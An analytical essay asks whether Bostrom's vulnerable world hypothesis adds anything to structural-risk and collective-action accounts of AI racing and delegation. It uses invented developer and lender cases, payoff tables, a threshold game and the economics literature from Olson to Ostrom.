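# What the vulnerable world hypothesis adds to structural-risk and collective-action accounts of AI

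## Three ways of describing AI racing and delegation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless people govern the world far more effectively than they do now. He meant technology of every sort, and most of his examples come from nuclear weapons, biology and the climate. Part of his concern resembles a worry among people who study artificial intelligence (AI), that competition may push companies and states to build AI faster than they can make it safe, and to hand it more and more of the decisions that people used to make.

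There are already two other ways to describe that behaviour. Some political scientists speak of structural risk, because the danger comes from the situation the actors are in. Economists speak of a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. It is an open question whether Bostrom's hypothesis adds anything to these accounts of AI or only renames what they cover.

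### Two cases

Suppose an AI developer has set aside ten weeks to test a new model before release. In the fourth week, its managers learn that a rival will release a comparable model within days, so they squeeze the remaining tests into two weeks and release the model. Nobody at the company thinks the tests are worthless, and they would have taken the full ten weeks if the rival had been a year behind. This is racing, which means developing or releasing AI faster than safety work can follow because rivals might otherwise get ahead. The alternative is pacing, which means keeping AI capability close to the level that safety work can handle.

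Suppose a lender uses AI to sort loan applications while its staff decide on them. Two competitors let their AI systems make the decisions, and their customers get an answer in minutes. The lender starts to lose applicants, so it lets its own system approve loans below a certain sum. A year later it raises the sum. This is an example of delegation, which means handing tasks and decisions to AI systems step by step, with each step seeming worthwhile to whoever takes it. The managers may well be right that every step is worthwhile, and the loans may be no worse than before.

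Neither company exists, but both have counterparts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly fits the first case. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to commit to taking alone the measures it recommends for the whole industry. Its reason is that if one developer paused while rivals went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The episode therefore shows a developer loosening a promise because of what rivals might do, which is weaker evidence of racing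 than a cancelled test would be.

The consulting firm EY and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41 per cent said that agents could make or approve material business decisions in their organizations, while 6 per cent had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. These figures don't show whether firms delegate because their competitors do or simply because they like the savings. Oversight may also benefit the organizations that pay for it, since, according to EY (2026), those with such controls were more likely to report greater savings.

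Delegation can also be reversed. In a July 2026 VentureBeat survey, 75 per cent of respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents said their organizations let the agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reported that the share was 56 per cent by August. The 19-point drop in a month may partly reflect differences in who answered, but it is still a reason not to define delegation as irreversible.

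### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no one can put a ball back after drawing it. The informal version of the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The formal version is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually reach a set of capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

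That last phrase carries much of the weight. The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where states see their vital security at stake.
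- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Neither the developer nor the lender has any need of the apocalyptic residual. Ordinary commercial motives are enough for both.

Bostrom also defines "devastation" as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. He calculates that such a death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, as a share of population. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be large enough to outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger surveillance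 and global government. He also mentions a stricter existential-risk version of the hypothesis, which concerns extinction or permanent damage to humanity's future. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, each with an imagined example. A Type-1 vulnerability makes mass destruction so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about, as in "easy nukes", where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A Type-2a vulnerability gives a few powerful actors the ability to each cause devastation and incentives to act in ways that cause or risk it, as in "safe first strike", where the nuclear power that attacks first escapes nearly unharmed. A Type-2b vulnerability gives a great many actors incentives to do something slightly damaging,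 and the combined effect is devastating. In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so everyday driving, farming and power generation add up to fifteen or twenty degrees of warming. A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that people take unintentionally, as in "surprising strangelets", where a physics experiment sets off a reaction that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

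Bostrom's warming example adds the idea of a threshold, the level of combined harmful activity beyond which disaster follows. He suggests that greenhouse gases might build up for a long time with little visible harm before temperatures rise sharply. While the total is well below the threshold, someone who adds a little to it does almost no visible damage.

Of the two AI cases, the lender's fits the wording of Type-2b more easily. A very large number of firms, hospitals, ministries and households might delegate to AI. Each would gain a little money or time, and none could bring about a disaster alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even if every AI system did as its user intended, competitive incentives and coordination failures may drive people to rely on AI more and more, and so transfer power to it, until human feedback no longer steers society. The position paper *Humanity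 Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with what people want partly because they could not run without people's participation. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens, along with explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice.

However, this reading is difficult to reconcile with the devastation threshold. People could lose their influence over institutions without an unusual number of deaths and while GDP rose every year, which would meet neither criterion. The existential-risk version might cover this outcome, since it refers to humanity's blighted future, but anyone who relies on that version has changed hypotheses and should say so.

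Developers pose a different difficulty for the Type-2b reading. It requires "a great many" actors, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. One could still defend the reading by counting choices instead of companies, since each shortened test or postponed repair, at each developer and over many releases, adds a little to a common danger. But if releasing one badly tested model could be catastrophic by itself, a single company has the power to devastate, and Type-2a fits better. Bostrom himself classifies the race to superintelligence as Type-2a. Calling AI racing and delegation a Type-2b vulnerability is therefore an interpretation that needs testing.

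The rival's role also affects the diagnosis. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for disasters that result from bad luck, where the key actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination. If the developer had faced no competitor and its managers had cut the tests because they wrongly believed the model was harmless, the case would be Type-0.

### Structural risk

In the late 2010s, writers on AI policy commonly divided the dangers into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a third perspective, structural risk, which views risk as arising from the incentives and environment in which actors operate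 rather than from one actor's malice or error. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), covers much of the same material under "systemic risks".

A thought experiment about changing a single agent makes the idea usable. Someone worried about misuse imagines changing one malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. In both cases, the change makes harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that in many other situations, changing one agent would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

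Their best worked example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures, which only the structural description captures.

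AI can also change the structure in which people act, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one state find another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear that it could no longer strike back, and might escalate early in a crisis even though its aims were purely defensive.

If more cautious managers ran the lender, applicants would go to its competitors and the sector as a whole would delegate about as much as before, which is the mark of a structural risk. Influence also runs both ways between the lender and its market. Competition pushes the lender to delegate, and once it answers applicants in minutes, its customers expect the same of every other lender, which makes it harder for the next firm to resist delegating.

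The thought experiment gives a less definite answer for the developer. Even if its managers finish the ten weeks of tests, much of the danger remains, because the rival's model still comes out and other companies are close behind. But in a field of four or five companies, one that refuses to cut corners removes a noticeable share of the risky releases, and its example may influence the others. Part of the risk then depends on who runs the company, which a structural account was supposed to make unimportant.

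### Collective-action problems

In a collective-action problem, each actor's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than if they had all shown restraint. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly describes AI competition as a race in which taking part may serve each participant's short-term interest while making the outcome worse for humanity. Economists have several ways to explain how such problems arise, and they are not interchangeable.

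The simplest description is the externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. Suppose a developer gains *G* by releasing early, early release adds an expected harm *H* to the world, and the developer bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers and danger to its own staff. A self-interested developer releases early whenever *G* is greater than *sH*, but when everyone's costs are counted, early release is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *H*. If the developer bears one hundredth of the harm, it will release early for a gain of $1 million whenever the expected harm is below $100 million. A monopolist would have the same incentive. A rival raises *G*, because by delaying, the developer would lose its place in the market as well as some weeks of sales.

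Safety can also be a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose each of ten developers can spend 3 units on safety work, and each contribution is worth 1 unit to each of the ten, including the contributor. If all contribute, each receives 10 units and spends 3, for a net gain of 7. A developer that free rides, keeping its money while the other nine contribute, gains 9. Every developer has the same incentive to free ride, so probably nobody contributes and all get nothing. Grey and Segerie give the example of a company that gains when competitors improve their security, because the whole field becomes less vulnerable, but would rather not bear the expense itself.

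With only two developers, a small table can distinguish two situations that people easily confuse. The numbers are invented payoffs for the developer whose choices label the rows, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival tests in full | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests in full | 3 | 0 |
| Developer cuts testing | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a coordination game | 1 |

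In the first case, where the payoff for cutting while the rival tests in full is 4, the developer does better by cutting whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests in full, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cuts. The rival reasons in the same way, so both cut and end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it. Trust does not help either, because a developer certain that its rival will test still does better by cutting.

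The game changes if the payoff for cutting corners while the rival tests falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a developer that did so would look reckless and lose customers, or because its managers fear the model they would be releasing. A developer then does best to test if its rival tests (3 against 2), but still does best to cut if its rival cuts. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and which one results depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability a developer assigns to its rival testing, then testing is worth 3*p* on average and cutting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so testing is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* at every value of *p*.

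Changing this one number changes what could help. In the coordination game, it may be enough for an inspector to let each side see that the other is testing, while in the prisoner's dilemma the inspector needs the power to impose a penalty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a version of the coordination game between states, which it calls a "Trust" world. Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that it will pause while the other races on to a risky victory. Strictly, a coordination game meets the definition of a collective-action problem only when each side expects the other to cut, because only then is cutting its own best choice.

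It is unclear from the story which game the developer is in. Its managers cut the tests because a rival was close, and players in either game could do that. To tell which game it is, we would need to know whether they would still have cut the tests if they had firm proof that the rival was testing in full.

The lender's case is even less certain, because it may not be a collective-action problem. If every lender delegates and every customer gets a quicker and cheaper loan, the outcome in the bottom right of the table is better than the one in the top left. There is a problem only if delegation does some harm that the lenders don't take into account. One such harm may be the loss of people who know how to judge a loan without AI. Grey and Segerie argue that each decision to rely on AI makes it slightly harder to act without it, until going back becomes practically impossible. On that view,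 human competence is a public good that each lender depletes slightly when it lets another loan officer go. Whether the loss is large is an empirical question that can't be answered from the payoff table.

### Four tests of a framing

The three vocabularies overlap a good deal. One merely relabels another if a reader can translate everything said in the first into the second without loss. That is hard to judge in the abstract, so it helps to split the question into four smaller questions.

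The vulnerable world framing may distinguish cases that the others merge. An economist can describe the developer and the lender with the same payoff table, changing only the names of the choices. Bostrom's types would separate them if the developer fell under Type-2a and the lender under Type-2b. This distinction would be useful only if it made a difference to something else, such as how many parties must agree before the danger decreases.

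It is hard to test whether the vulnerable world hypothesis predicts anything different from the other accounts, because it gives no date, only "at some point", and no measure of how far civilization has to leave the semi-anarchic default condition. Ten more years without a disaster would not count against it. A useful prediction must concern something people can observe before a disaster, such as whether a few developers hold back with no global authority to make them. Game theorists have a definite answer for each version of the payoff table: developers never hold back in the one-off prisoner's dilemma, but they do in the coordination game when each thinks it more likely than not that the other will too.

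A comparison of the framings' policy implications has to use a single list of policies, such as legal liability, outside audits, an international agreement and monitoring of the computing hardware that developers use. The test is whether people who accept one framing have reason to rank these policies differently from people who accept another. Almost any policy fits almost any framing, so it proves little that one of them brings treaties or surveillance to mind.

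The Type-2b reading calls for different evidence from the other two. An analyst of structural risk would find out what pressures reached the lender's managers and where those pressures came from. An economist would want to know what the firm gained by each step and who bore the costs. Someone using the Type-2b reading would try to find out how many lenders can hand over their decisions before nobody is left who could take the work back. Without at least a rough estimate of that threshold, they cannot tell from a figure such as EY's 41 per cent whether the danger is near or far off.

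## The case that Type-2b only renames a collective-action problem

Economists would recognize nearly every part of Bostrom's definition of a Type-2b vulnerability. It describes a collective-action problem in which the externality is a small contribution to a disaster. If the whole definition translates into a game that economists already know how to solve, "Type-2b" may be just a new label.

### The threshold game

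Suppose each of *N* actors decides whether to take some action. Whoever takes it gains *b*. If at least a share *k* of the actors take it, disaster follows and every actor loses *L*, including those who held back. The threshold number of actors, *T*, is *kN* rounded up. *L* is larger than *b*, so every actor would prefer nobody acting to everybody acting.

Acting always gains an actor *b*, but it sets off the disaster only if exactly *T* − 1 others act. If fewer do, there is no disaster either way, and if more do, the disaster happens anyway. Let *q* be the probability that exactly *T* − 1 others act. On average, acting is worth *b* − *qL* more than holding back, so holding back is better only if *b* is less than *qL*.

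Suppose 100 lenders are each deciding whether to hand all their loan approvals to AI. Each gains 1 unit by doing so, but if 60 or more do it, too few people will still know how to judge a loan when the systems fail, and every lender will lose 20 units. If a lender expects each of the others to delegate with a probability of 0.6, there is about an 8 per cent chance that exactly 59 of them will, in which case its own choice to delegate would trigger the loss. Delegating therefore adds an expected loss of 1.6 units (8 per cent of 20). This is more than the 1 unit it would gain, so the lender does not delegate.

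Now suppose there are 10,000 lenders and nothing else changes. The chance of being decisive falls to about 0.8 per cent and the expected loss to 0.16 units, so the lender delegates. If all 10,000 reason the same way, each gains 1 unit but loses 20, ending up 19 units worse off than if none had delegated.

These figures favor restraint because they assume that the expected number of delegating lenders is at the threshold. In that case, the chance of being decisive shrinks only with the square root of *N*, so having a hundred times as many actors makes it ten times smaller. The chance can be far lower when the expected number is not at the threshold. If a lender in the group of 100 expects each of the others to delegate with a probability of 0.8, its chance of being decisive is about two in a million. If an actor has no idea what the others will do, and thinks any number of them from none to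 all is equally likely to delegate, its chance is exactly 1/*N*.

Bostrom's definition needs "a great many" actors because a large *N* makes *q* so small that even a trivial private gain exceeds *qL*. The game also covers something close to Type-2a. If *T* is 1, any single actor can cause the disaster, and an actor that expects someone else to cause it anyway has no selfish reason to hold back. An economist can therefore treat Type-2a and Type-2b as low and high values of *T*.

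### The outcome just short of disaster

Suppose the 100 lenders know that the threshold is exactly 60 and can see one another's choices. If 59 have delegated, this is an equilibrium, because no lender can do better by changing its choice alone. Any of the 59 that stopped would give up its gain when there is no disaster to prevent, while any other lender that started would be the sixtieth and would lose 20 units to gain 1. Universal delegation is also an equilibrium, since a lender that stopped would give up its gain and prevent nothing. These are the only equilibria in which no lender chooses at random.

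The outcome at the brink is also the best one for the group as a whole. The lenders gain 59 units in total, compared with nothing if they all hold back and a loss of 1,900 if they all delegate. But this outcome is unfair, because the 41 lenders whose restraint keeps everyone safe gain nothing, and each of them would rather be among the 59.

Economists who study threshold public goods describe the same game in terms of contributions. A group gets some benefit, such as a bridge, only if enough members pay towards it. Here, lenders contribute by holding back. The trade keeps enough people who can judge a loan if 41 lenders hold back, but not if only 40 do. A forty-second lender that held back would lose money without changing the outcome.

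The economist's version of Type-2b is more informative than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because it includes the brink. Bostrom describes actors with an incentive to act. That fits the equilibrium where everyone acts, but at the brink the holdouts have a strong incentive not to. He also says that devastation is extremely likely by default, yet if people knew exactly where the threshold was, they might stop just short of it without any world government.

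However, the lenders can stop at the brink only if they know the threshold very precisely, so a vague threshold is much more dangerous than a sharp one. Suppose they know only that the threshold is one of *W* equally likely numbers. One more delegation then sets off the disaster with a probability of at most 1/*W*, so the expected loss is at most *L*/*W*. Fear of the threshold can restrain a lender only if *L*/*W* is greater than *b*, which means *W* must be less than *L*/*b*. With a loss of 20 and a gain of 1, the lenders would have to narrow the threshold down to fewer than 20 possible numbers. If *W* is greater than 20, every lender does better to delegate whatever the others do, and the only equilibrium is the disaster.

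### Bostrom's income example

Bostrom gives a simple example that fits this game almost exactly. He imagines a private action, available to nearly everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their annual income. If half the world's population, about 4.1 billion people, takes it, civilization is devastated.

Someone who earns $20,000 a year might consider devastation as bad as losing fifty years' income, or $1 million. If *X* is 1 per cent, the action saves this person $200. If they have no idea how many others will take it, their chance of being decisive is one in 8.2 billion, and the expected loss from acting is about a hundredth of a cent. Even in the case most favourable to restraint, where everyone else in effect tosses a coin, the chance is about one in 113,000 and the expected loss about $9. A purely selfish person would therefore act for a saving of $10, which is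 0.05 per cent of their income. Even near the brink, they would hold back only if they knew the threshold to within 5,000 people out of 8.2 billion, because *L* is 5,000 times *b*.

Bostrom assumes that few people would take the action if *X* were zero, and that more would as *X* rises. The critical value of *X* is the smallest saving that would tempt half of all people. Bostrom thinks it may be less than 1 per cent, and his evidence is how little most people give to global charity. Someone who will not give up 1 per cent of their income to help strangers may not forgo a saving of the same size to protect them either.

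He adds the caveat that people may accept a much larger sacrifice to avoid contributing to a global harm than to contribute to a global good. Plenty of people who give nothing to famine relief would refuse $200 to poison a well. But an ordinary action that billions of others also take feels less like poisoning a well, so charitable giving may still be a fair guide to how much people would sacrifice.

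An economist can add generosity to the game by supposing that someone gives each stranger's loss a fraction *a* of the weight they give their own. If they have no idea what others will do, their chance of being decisive is 1/*N*, but if they are decisive, their restraint saves nearly *N* other people. These cancel, so the expected harm to others, as this person weighs it, is about *aL* however large the population is. In the example, they would turn down the $200 if *a* were above one five-thousandth. The argument that large numbers defeat restraint therefore holds for selfish people and for generous people who feel sure of the outcome, but not for a slightly generous person who thinks it could go either way.

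On these figures, if *X* is under 1 per cent, as Bostrom guesses, the typical person gives a stranger's loss less than one five-thousandth of the weight they give their own. He doubts that moral persuasion would help much, because doubling *X* from 1 to 2 per cent would prevent calamity only where the private gain fell between those two values.

### Olson, Hardin, Schelling and Ostrom

Economists and others had worked out most of this logic decades before Bostrom wrote. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act on a shared interest because no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. Members therefore do not contribute unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward. The shrinking *q* in the threshold game is one version of his point.

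Spreading harm across many actors leads to the same result in a different way. Dasdan (2026) explains in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that if the gain from acting and the total harm it causes are fixed, and each actor bears only about 1/*N* of that harm, the incentive to act grows with *N*. In the threshold game, each actor bears all of *L*, but the chance that one actor's choice makes a difference shrinks as *N* grows.

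In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) pictured herdsmen on a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals. Hardin saw pollution similarly. He wrote that a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream often has difficulty seeing why he has no natural right to muddy the water flowing past his door. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", because he thought any social arrangement that produces responsibility involves some coercion. Bostrom's case for stronger governance resembles this argument, which is half a century older.

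The closest precursor to the threshold game is in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), which covers either-or choices where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. Schelling began with ice hockey players who went without helmets even though most of them thought it foolish. One player said that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

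Schelling was especially interested in the smallest coalition that gains from restraint while everyone else carries on as before. In one of his examples, a harbour clogs if more than 40 vessels use it at once, and shipowners can agree to sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must join, so that only 30 of their vessels sail at once alongside the other 10. With 120 owners, all must join. Each new owner raises the required membership by one and a half, so a coalition that was big enough last year may be too small this year even if nobody has left.

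For AI, this raises the question of whether the danger depends on the share of firms that delegate or on how many do. If it depends on the number, new firms can undo the restraint of existing ones. Bostrom avoids the question in his income example by fixing the threshold at half the population.

Schelling also found cases in which size helps. If the benefit of restraint depends on how many people practise it, a small population may be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, while a larger one with the same payoffs has a second, better equilibrium. The larger population has enough people to make restraint worthwhile for each of them if the others join. Olson's rule about large groups is therefore only a tendency, and Bostrom's "great many actors" do not by themselves guarantee a bad result.

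The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found real-world exceptions. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations under rules they made themselves. Dasdan's summary lists small groups, clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and the capacity to monitor among the conditions that helped. The few leading AI developers meet at least the first condition, but the thousands of lenders, hospitals and ministries that might delegate to AI do not, and any of them could start delegating without the others noticing. Ostrom's evidence is therefore more encouraging about racing than about delegation, the case that best fits Type-2b.

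### The same vocabulary applied to AI

Writers on AI have borrowed from this literature. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) leaves open whether an AI race will produce a collective-action problem and how severe it would be. It also points out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, a coordination game like the one in the earlier payoff table. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models the ethical development of AI as a social dilemma.

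Robert de Neufville's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarizes a review of such work that he wrote with Seth Baum. They distinguish situations where individual and collective interests diverge, as in a dangerous race, from those where they mostly align, as in agreeing on a common technical platform. They also ask whether anyone can keep others from using a good, whether one person's use leaves less for the rest, and whether the outcome depends on one actor or some combination of actors.

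That last question, which de Neufville and Baum took from the general theory of collective action, is close to Bostrom's distinction between Type-2a and Type-2b. The questions about goods also help separate the two AI cases. The room left below a threshold is like Hardin's pasture, because nobody can easily keep a lender out of it and every lender that delegates uses some of it up. A published method for making models safer is different, because any developer can use it without leaving less for the others.

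*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns, however, that some safety measures may also advance AI capabilities. A developer that contributed such a measure would add to both the public good and the hazard.

De Neufville and Baum think a race could bring useful AI sooner, but becomes dangerous when the developers' interest in speed diverges from everyone's interest in safety. They think none of the usual remedies (government regulation, private markets and community self-organization) is likely to solve every AI problem alone. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, they also found that writers on AI had generally not drawn enough on the wider social science of collective action. An economist could take this as a reason to apply existing work, such as Schelling's, before adding new categories such as Type-2b.

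Dasdan makes the strongest claim for a shared structure. He sets out five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, an either-or choice that harms others, the two payoff conditions of the prisoner's dilemma, and difficulty in enforcing cooperation. He proves that the two payoff conditions guarantee that a single play of the game has only one equilibrium, which is worse for everyone than cooperation. He argues that overgrazing, bank runs and AI development all share this structure when their payoffs meet these conditions.

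In the threshold game, defecting does not always pay when the threshold is sharp and everyone knows where it is, because an actor whose defection would cross the threshold does better to hold back. That proviso then fails, and Dasdan's theorem does not apply. The theorem does apply when the threshold is vague enough, so the same technology could be a structural tragedy or not, depending on what people know about the threshold. Dasdan also ranks AI governance above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs on a "Tragedy Index", but he assigned the underlying scores himself, so the ranking only records his judgement.

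*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Those who rated "competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, gave it on average a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations added no new safeguards. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the figure fell to 7 per cent.

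Saeri and colleagues describe developers' weak incentives to invest in safety as "collective-action problems", because the developer pays for caution while society at large gets the benefit. This is their interpretation of the ratings, and they did not ask the panel to choose between theories. The interpretation has some support, since some experts mentioned race pressures and first-mover advantages when explaining their answers.

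The study is weaker evidence about Bostrom's hypothesis because Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, or losses of more than $100 billion, as catastrophic. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or about 1.2 billion. The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent also suggests that the panel expected ordinary, cost-effective measures to remove more than half of the danger from racing, although the researchers described those measures so briefly that each expert may have imagined different ones.

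### What the translation leaves out

Bostrom evidently did not mean Type-2b as a rival to the economics of collective action, since he uses the economists' terms himself. He writes that states that could gain from a devastating first strike face "a collective action problem", and he calls nuclear disarmament the "most obvious collective action problem" that the world has failed to solve. In an endnote he also counts global warming as a collective action problem, and in discussing his Type-2b warming example he worries about states that "free-ride" on other states' emissions cuts. He wants global institutions that could manage "the very worst kinds of tragedy of the commons".

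The best reply to the economist is that Type-2b does translate into a collective-action game, but the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a claim that the game does not contain. The game can be used to predict what actors will do given certain values of *N*, *b*, *k* and *L*. It does not imply that anyone will ever invent a technology with those values, or that *L* will ever be as large as the devastation of civilization. The hypothesis is a claim about exactly that. Someone could accept everything in Olson and Schelling and still reject it, perhaps because they expect protective inventions to arrive before the dangerous ones. The economist has therefore shown that the category Type-2b contains little that is new, but the claim that such vulnerabilities lie ahead needs its own evidence.

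A different objection applies to both Bostrom and the economist. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue that coordination games are often too narrow a model of how people decide things together. Such games typically involve a few agents, or a few types of agent, and a fixed set of explicit rules. They also focus attention on failures such as the tragedy of the commons rather than on how a group can achieve more than its members could separately. Yang and Sandberg prefer to ask how well a group gathers and uses the information scattered among its members.

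The complaint about small numbers does not apply to Schelling, whose method works for a population of any size. The point about information is compatible with the threshold game, in which better knowledge of the threshold can determine whether players stop just short of disaster or cause it. Yang and Sandberg also cite experiments in which a committed minority of about 25 per cent overturned a social convention. The game also allows for committed minorities, since 41 lenders that refused to delegate on principle would keep the other 59 safe.

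Their objection to fixed rules is harder to answer. The threshold game treats *b* as a constant, but in the lending market *b* grows as competitors delegate, so the initial payoffs do not show where the process will end.

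## The case that structural-risk accounts already cover the same ground

People who study structural risk ask where the payoffs come from and how the actors' own choices change them. If they can already explain why firms race and delegate, and why the pressure to do so grows, Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability may be another name for something political scientists described in the same year he did.

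### Influence in both directions

Looking only at the last step in a chain of causes also narrows the search for remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to propose ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, or punishment for culpable individuals. None of these would have helped with the European railways before the First World War, because nobody misused the trains and they ran as their designers intended. On one prominent interpretation, the train schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which made it harder to contain a crisis in which many leaders thought they were defending themselves. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

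The railways changed the situation in which people made decisions. In the Uber crash, the situation affected the technology, because commercial pressure influenced the engineers' decisions about the car. For any AI risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore ask both how AI affects the structure in which people make decisions and how that structure affects decisions about AI.

Racing seems to belong under both questions. It fits the second because the developer cut its tests in response to a close rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote a military parallel from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their "machine speed" put it at a disadvantage. Racing also fits the first question because an impressive release can make the competition look more winner-take-all, which gives every other developer more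 to lose by waiting.

Delegation begins with AI's effect on the structure, because the first lenders to delegate change what customers expect of other lenders. An economist could add a rising *b* to the threshold game, but would need the structural account to explain why *b* rises and how fast.

Similar pressures operate inside organizations. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that, however capable their systems become, AI developers face the same structural dynamics as the organizations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The comparison suggests what to look for inside a company, but three cases chosen because they ended in disaster can't show how often organizations under such pressure avoid one.

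### A perspective or a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective on risk. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warn against the easy mistake of treating structural risks as a third category alongside misuse and accidents. The Uber crash had structural causes and was also partly an accident. If any risk can be viewed from a structural perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

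In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger wanted to abandon both labels. He argued that "accident" suggests something unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects most of the danger to come from somewhat selfish people who will accept a little extra risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves, which is very close to Bostrom's description of Type-2b. Krueger also thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone reject that kind of claim, although he recommends their post as a primer.

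Several readers of Krueger's post disagreed with him about the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that made it sound as if no particular person or organization had done wrong. Krueger agreed that Shah had a point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

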